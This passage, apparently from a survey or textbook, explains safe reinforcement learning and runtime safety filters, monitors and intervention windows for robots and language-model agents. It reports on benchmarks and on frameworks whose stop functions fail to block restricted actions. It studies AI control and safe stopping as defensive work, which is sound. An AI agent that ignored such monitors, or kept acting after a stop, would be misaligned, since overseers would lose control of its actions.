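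The comparison has other weaknesses. As in Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, Recovery RL may look more cautious than it is if its critic ignored the overrides. DEA-RRL also trains its critic differently and keeps it fixed during task learning, so the new boundary may not explain the whole improvement. Both methods first learned from 2 million recorded transitions, half from an unprotected agent's training and half from random actions, and the table leaves out the violations in those recordings.

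In a further test on the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues took a policy trained without protection and added the DEA-RRL override only afterwards. The combined policy earned a return of 13.3, almost twice the 7.0 of the policy trained with the override, even though the override acted in 78% of steps. The researchers suggest that the override makes this task harder to explore, so the agent needs more time. A filter may therefore halve the return after a realistic amount of training, even if it would not reduce it after unlimited training. However, training without protection had caused more than 31,000 violations.

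### Adding pessimism only where the critic is unsure

Some critics overstate risk on purpose, as described earlier. If such a critic gives braking, coasting and accelerating almost the same high risk, the policy can't learn from it which action is better. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to avoid this by varying how much pessimism the critic adds. Their Uncertain Safety Critic weights the extra pessimism for each recorded state and action by

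$$\log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where u measures how strongly that example could still change the critic. A familiar, low-cost example with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1. An unfamiliar, high-cost one with u = 10 gets 4.8, or 50 times as much. After each update, the method also takes the most uncertain examples and moves their predicted costs towards those of similar examples about which the critic is more confident.

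The table shows the average reward and cost per episode:

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
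| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues summarise this as about 40% fewer safety violations with competitive or higher reward. The 40% matches the two button tasks, but only relative to the agent with no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, the new critic's cost was 3% lower on CarButton2 and 8% higher on CarButton1. Many of these differences are smaller than the reported variation. The reward result is stronger because the new critic recovered the performance that older critics had lost on the button tasks, while keeping costs far below those of the agent with no safety critic.

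On CarGoal2, the researchers also compared the critics' cost maps with the true hazards. The error in the slope, which the policy uses to choose which way to move, was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. But the method can still be too cautious. On HalfCheetah, a version without the final correction step earned a reward of 6.64, compared with 3.76 for the full method, though its cost was also higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.20.

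### Enlarging a safe set one step at a time

An agent can also start with a small safe set and enlarge it as it gathers evidence. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an influential version called SafeMDP. In SafeMDP, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It can take noisy measurements of the safety margin only in the state it currently occupies.

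From these measurements, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the margin at other places, together with its uncertainty. The agent uses the lower end of this range, l(s). It also assumes that the margin changes by at most L per metre. A new place s then counts as safe if some place s′ in the current safe set satisfies

$$l(s') - L \cdot \text{distance}(s, s') > 0 .$$

Suppose a rover has measured a margin of 6 ± 1 at place A, so the lower end is 5, and L is 2 per metre. B, D and E lie in a line from A, and C lies in another direction:

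| Place | Distance from A | Lowest possible margin | Can the rover get there and back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 m | 3 | yes | added |
| C | 1 m | 3 | it could not climb back out | left out |
| D | 2 m | 1 | only through B | added in the next round |
| E | 3 m | −1 | not yet known | left out |

The rover drives to B and measures again. If the lower end of the margin's range there is 5, the lowest possible margin at E, 2 m further on, rises from −1 to 1. The rover can then add E once D is in the set. SafeMDP considers the places where a high reading would add new states, and measures the one with the most uncertain margin.

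If the assumptions hold, the agent stays safe with high probability and eventually finds everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on height maps of Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30°. Within 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version, which did not look for places that could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

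The researchers used a narrower uncertainty range than their proof requires, because the required range would have made the rover too cautious. The narrower range is meant to keep the rover safe in each round rather than over the whole run, so the successful test doesn't confirm the full guarantee.

Each assumption can make the set too small. With L = 4 instead of 2, the first measurement would certify places up to 1 m away but not those at 2 m. But if L is too low, the rover may drive somewhere unsafe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) traces the caution of related methods to coarse grids, wide uncertainty ranges and such limits on the rate of change. It also notes that exploration can't begin without an initial safe set or policy.

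### Faster and more selective expansion

Assuming a limit on how quickly the margin can change is unrealistic when a pedestrian may be standing in the next square. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) let the agent observe features of its surroundings from a distance, as a robot does with a laser scanner, and learn which features indicate danger.

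Their agent also sought reward while it explored, which made it stand still. When the most attractive state was not yet certified as safe, the agent often planned to wait one step and then go there, but at the next step it made the same plan. The researchers solved this by sending the agent to the most uncertain safe state whenever its preferred next state was not yet certified.

In a 25 × 25 grid world, the agent took no unsafe actions and learned faster than a version that explored the whole safe set before looking for reward. An agent that ignored safety took 3.4 unsafe actions on average. Because the method explores selectively, it isn't guaranteed to find the entire safe region. It also needs a grid, which the researchers consider far from practical for real applications.

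Computation is another obstacle, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the work for a Gaussian process by about eight. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however much data the agent has. In tests on grid worlds and Martian terrain, they report finding nearly three times as many safe states as with a Gaussian process, with no violations. But some uncertainty always remains, because averaging over a neighbourhood blurs differences within it. If the safety margin can change by 2 per metre and the neighbourhood has a radius of half a metre, the uncertainty never falls below 1. A state with a margin below 1 may then stay excluded however often the agent measures it.

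Other recent methods drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* requires safe arrival and return even when actions have random effects. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep several models of the dynamics and require a plan to be safe in all of them. For example, if three models predict that the car needs 13, 15 and 19 m to stop from 6 m/s, the car must have more than 19 m left. Once new data bring all three predictions to 15 m, it may travel at 6 m/s with 16 m left. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on real robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the agent a bonus for informative behaviour, so that it enlarges the safe set while searching for reward.

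Even with better estimates, the rover can't explore its way to a second safe plain beyond a crater if every route there might be unsafe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the same point about safe policies that are cut off from those already known. The rover could reach the second plain only with outside knowledge, such as a satellite image that shows a safe route.

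### Who may move the boundary

All these methods enlarge the set of states that the agent knows to be acceptable, without changing the definition of acceptable. Turchetta and colleagues set their rover's limit at 25°, although the rover could climb 30°. More measurements of the terrain can show that a slope is 24° and therefore allowed, but not that the limit should be 28°. Because the limit exists to protect the rover, engineers could reasonably raise it after testing the rover on steeper slopes.

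Some boundaries are different because they express what people want. Suppose residents ask that a delivery drone stay at least 10 m from their windows. After a year without a collision, the operator has good evidence that 5 m would be physically safe. But the residents may have chosen 10 m for privacy or quiet, which the flight data don't measure. Reducing the distance would be a new decision about their homes, so it should require their agreement or that of a body entitled to decide for them. The operator is poorly placed to make that decision alone because it gains from shorter routes.

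The problem is harder when a program has learned the boundary from labels. A label of "unsafe" may mean that the drone would crash or that someone objects to its presence, and the program can't tell which unless the labels record the reason. The assumption of gradual change can also fail. Wind and distance to obstacles may be almost identical on both sides of a garden fence, so an expansion rule based on physical similarity would let the drone cross, even if it has permission to fly on only one side.

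One safeguard is to record the reason for each limit when people set it. The program could then update its estimates of physical danger automatically but submit any change to a value-based limit for approval. SABRE, the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, already refers undecided actions to a person, but it cannot check whether that person has the authority to permit them.

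## Safe sets for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text, calling software tools or operating a computer. Its state is much larger than the car's, which consists of two numbers. This state includes the whole conversation, every file and account the agent can reach, and facts the agent may never observe, such as a permission that someone has just withdrawn.

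Whether an action is unsafe depends on what it means and who has permitted it. Emailing a spreadsheet to the company's accountant may be the assigned task, while emailing it to a stranger is a violation. The two commands may differ by only one word, so text similarity is a poor margin function. There is also no equation for the recoverable set.

Plain text generation is the easiest case. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is always the text with that token added. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that allows only tokens that keep the expected safety of the finished text above a chosen floor. This defines a safe set of unfinished texts. When an agent can spend money or delete files, its actions have consequences outside the text.

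### A safe set in the model's own representation

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total price of the cart. The paper's system, ReGuard, learns a safety value and a conservative policy for such outcomes, although its only input is text.

The *latent state* z is the model's internal encoding of its recent observations and actions. The latent safe set is

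$$\Omega^* = \{\, z_0 : \exists\, \pi \text{ such that } D(z_t) \notin \text{unsafe set for all } t \ge 0 \,\},$$

where D translates a latent state back into an estimate of the state of the world. This is the recoverable set in the agent's own representation, made up of the latent states whose safety value (the smallest future margin under the best policy) is at least zero.

Suppose a cart contains items costing $30, $25, $15, $12 and $8, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $35, so the cart is recoverable with a margin of $15. But if the agent removes the $8 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $52, so it will overspend whatever it removes next. The original cart is therefore marginally safe, and a filter that checks only the command "remove the $8 item" would not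 flag it.

To train ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in simulation with the discounted safety Bellman equation. Each token counts as an action, but the world changes only when the model finishes its output. The last token therefore receives the margin of the next state, earlier tokens receive the current margin, and discounting applies only between complete outputs. The researchers also restricted the model to tokens that were likely under the original model, because choosing freely among 128,256 tokens tends to produce gibberish.

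ReGuard allows an agent's action if the action's safety value is positive and otherwise substitutes a different action. Most existing guardrails only refuse actions. In the main test, the agent steers a vehicle past two round obstacles and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Refusing an action cannot help here, because the vehicle moves at constant speed and cannot stop.

The researchers first let each policy steer for the whole run:

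| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, rated by that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, rated by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did best among the methods without access to the true state. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how newer ones would do.

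In a second test, the same ReGuard model supervised three other language models of different sizes. The main comparison was with the LlamaGuard classifier, which the researchers had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. Runs with LlamaGuard had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended when it refused an action. They reached the goal no more often than runs without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, because its warnings came too late for the vehicle to turn away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

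ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the model it started from, but GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without extra training.

In a third environment, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action in its prompt, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could determine that action itself.

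Latent safety filters offer no formal guarantee, and they need a simulator and a fixed definition of failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe state and an unsafe one can also share the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. For example, if the encoding omits whether a customer has withdrawn consent, the filter must either block permitted emails or allow forbidden ones.

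### Finding the moment to act

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to choose between letting an action proceed, asking for clarification and stopping the agent. It marks three steps in each unsafe recording. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible, the *boundary* is the first step that violates the policy, and the *last preventable step* is the last at which blocking the action still prevents the harm. The intervention window runs from the signal to the last preventable step.

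An invented example shows how their training scores work. The agent is preparing a sales report for an outside firm, and company policy forbids including customers' phone numbers:

| Proposed action | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the sales figures | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Plan to include phone numbers (signal) | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3. Format the report | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4. Copy the numbers into the report (boundary) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
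| 5. Write the covering email | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 6. Send the report (last preventable step) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, supplied the labels and a second model checked them. Gu and colleagues first trained the monitor on these labels with supervised learning. They then used reinforcement learning to compare its possible responses to the same step, so a missed violation at step 6 does not penalise a correct decision at step 1. They also had the monitor write rules from its own false alarms, and kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the sampled false alarms behind it and none of the known violations it was tested on.

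The researchers tested the monitor on 4,033 recordings from five benchmarks. StepGuard was the strongest earlier open-source monitor on their combined score:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
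| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

The smaller StepSafe model beat StepGuard on both measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol beat both StepSafe models. ShieldAgent missed little because it flagged almost two thirds of the safe runs. The last column is the closest the study comes to measuring task completion, but the recordings are fixed, so it does not show whether an agent would finish its task after a question or a stop. The timing results also depend on labels from a language model. Gu and colleagues found that the monitors ranked almost the same under these labels as under the benchmarks' own, but the benchmarks label only whole runs, so this is weak evidence that the labels for individual steps are right.

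*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent itself instead of adding a monitor. The agents do simulated household chores. A *safety-critical step* is one at which the agent can continue the task with either a safe or an unsafe action, and its choice determines whether the run is safe. If the task is to put a peach on a dirty plate, the agent can wipe the plate first or use it as it is.

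Hand-written rules in the simulator detect each violation, and GPT-4o identifies the step responsible where necessary. The program then returns the simulator to that step, and GPT-4o gives the agent a hint that helps it find a safe action. The researchers remove the hint and store the safe and unsafe actions as a pair. The agent first learns to imitate the safe actions, then to prefer each one to its unsafe counterpart. The results on 32 test tasks were as follows:

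| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Preferences between whole runs | 21 | 0 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 19 | 7 |
| Imitation, then preferences at the critical step | 19 | 9 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, and the final stage added only two safe completions. The researchers also used these 32 tasks to choose which version of each agent to report. On 138 variants with unfamiliar objects, safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9%, while overall completions fell from 80.3% to 69.4%. Imitation alone raised safe completions to 43.4%.

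For agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, label a whole run unsafe if any step triggers a forbidden event. The reward for a run is

$$r = e(s_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}\big],$$

where e scores the final state and 𝓗 is the set of forbidden events. One such event makes the product zero. The final state is not enough because an agent can type a password into a fake website, then go to the real one and finish the task. Both this run and a safe one can end on the same page.

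Programs supply these labels by checking, for example, the web address before each click. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 successful ordinary runs, 460 runs that avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals of harmful or impossible-to-complete-safely tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only. The benchmark OSWorld measures task completion, and OS-BLIND measures how often the agent avoids a harmful outcome:

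| Training | OSWorld | OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the safety gain. OS-BLIND does not distinguish an agent that avoids a hazard and finishes from one that refuses or fails, so the result is weak evidence of how well the event labels taught agents to continue safely. When the researchers replaced the avoided hazards with more refusals, the OS-BLIND score stayed at 66.7% but the OSWorld score fell to 43.2%, which suggests that the avoided hazards preserved useful behaviour.

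All four training methods used simulators, virtual computers or recordings. Their results are for agents and monitors that had already been trained, so they do not measure how many violations an override would prevent while an agent learns in a live system.

### Intervention windows and marginally safe states

An intervention window resembles the marginally safe region because in both, the choice of action can cause or prevent harm. At step 6 of the phone-number example, sending the report causes the harm and stopping avoids it, much as the choice between accelerating and braking decides the outcome at (4, 3).

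But a window describes one recorded run, while marginal safety depends on every action available in a state. At step 1, the agent could already have emailed the customer database to a stranger, so the state was marginally safe before the window opened. It would have been marginally safe even in a harmless run with no window. An agent with permanent access to email or a delete command may never be in a truly safe state. A takeover rule that acts in every marginally safe state would never let such an agent act, so the rule has to depend on the proposed action.

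The window also opens only when evidence of danger appears, whereas a car's braking distance does not depend on what an observer has noticed. If a file contains a false instruction that looks genuine, the agent may be one step from harm before any signal is visible.

The two also differ at the end, because StepSafe's window can continue after the boundary, when the agent has broken the policy but has not yet done irreversible harm. Those later steps can be marginally safe if the unsafe set contains only the final harm, but not if people include the policy breach in it, because the steps are then already violations.

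SafeBranch's safety-critical step is closer to a marginally safe state, since both a safe and an unsafe action must be available. However, it excludes states where the only safe action is to give up the task.

### Which guarantees carry over

The proof that an exact takeover rule protects any task policy does not depend on wheels or motors. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, apply a probabilistic version to software. An engineer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder, and a filter permits certain types of tool call in each state. The highest possible risk of harm within k steps is

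$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in \text{permitted}(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s'),$$

with V equal to 1 in the unsafe set and 0 after a safe stop. The maximum covers the worst choice any model could make, so a company can replace the model without recomputing the bound.

In their tests, one filter supervised seven controllers, six of them built on language models, with no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the average violation rate is about 0.3%. The filter also remained safe against a hazard missing from the logs, while a simpler method that relied on the logged frequencies certified an unsafe system as safe.

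The guarantee depends on conditions that software meets only in part. First, the environment's dynamics must be known. Baheri and Wei estimate the transition probabilities from logs, but someone must still list every possible result of each call, and the estimates need a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with two possible results, and the certificate should hold with 95% confidence. If a call has caused no harm in 1,000 logged uses, their formula still gives an upper bound of 6.4% on the chance of harm per call. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about four million uses. Second, the environment must respond in the same way to every model. This may be true of a file system, but it will not be true of a human negotiator.

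Complete observation is harder to achieve because the chosen facts must contain everything that affects what happens next. If conversation details outside those facts can shift the transition probabilities by a total of η, the bound on risk rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.01 and 50 steps, the increase is up to 25 percentage points. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) notes that the true state of a software service may be hidden from the agent, and lists faults such as revoked permissions and a reply that is lost after a change is completed.

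Only some actions by language-model agents are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the world, some of which are permanent. Restoring a file can undo a deletion, but an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it. *Planarian* (2026) adds that a rollback must keep local files, remote services and the agent's context consistent. Otherwise, the context might still show that the agent created a database that no longer exists. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, especially for external effects such as payments. Baheri and Wei avoid relying on rollback by treating every harm as permanent.

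Finally, they assume that a conservative action is always available. Their filter always permits HALT, which hands control to a person, and they assume this ends the run safely. A filter that permits only HALT meets any risk limit, but they call it "safe and useless".

### Stopping halfway through an operation

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new server, and the monitor stops it at one of four moments:

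| Moment of the stop | What remains | Safe to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | The old server works | Yes |
| Halfway through copying | The old server works, and a partial copy exists | Yes, if the copy is secure |
| After taking the shop offline | Customers cannot order | No |
| After new orders start going to the new server, but before old ones arrive | Each server has only some of the orders | No |

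In the last two cases, a safe policy has to do something. In the third, it could put the old server back online, but in the fourth it also has to merge the orders or finish the move. Stopping is therefore safe only at some points in the operation, just as switching off a drone's rotors is safe only on the ground.

A lost reply causes a similar problem. If the agent pays an invoice and the confirmation never arrives, stopping may leave a completed payment unrecorded, and trying again may pay the invoice twice. The agent first has to check the account to see whether the payment went through.

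An agent may need to take several actions to pause safely. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) counts an interruption as safe when the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves its progress, reports its status and waits for permission to resume. The software must also enforce the stop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that the pause, cancel and timeout functions in several agent frameworks are not guaranteed to block restricted actions while the agent is supposed to be stopped.

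Some systems try to undo the completed steps of a failed operation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. This works for a reservation that the agent can cancel, but not for a message that someone has read. In other cases, the agent should refuse only part of the task. In one test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the agent should refuse to delete the user's working folder but complete the harmless parts of the request.

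A designer could add "the shop is offline" to the facts that Baheri and Wei's filter tracks. But HALT would not bring the shop back, so their assumption that stopping is safe would be false while the shop is offline, and a continuing outage would count as a safe ending under the certificate. To cover this case, the filter would need to use a tested recovery procedure in place of HALT, and to check that the procedure could still work before letting the agent take the shop offline.
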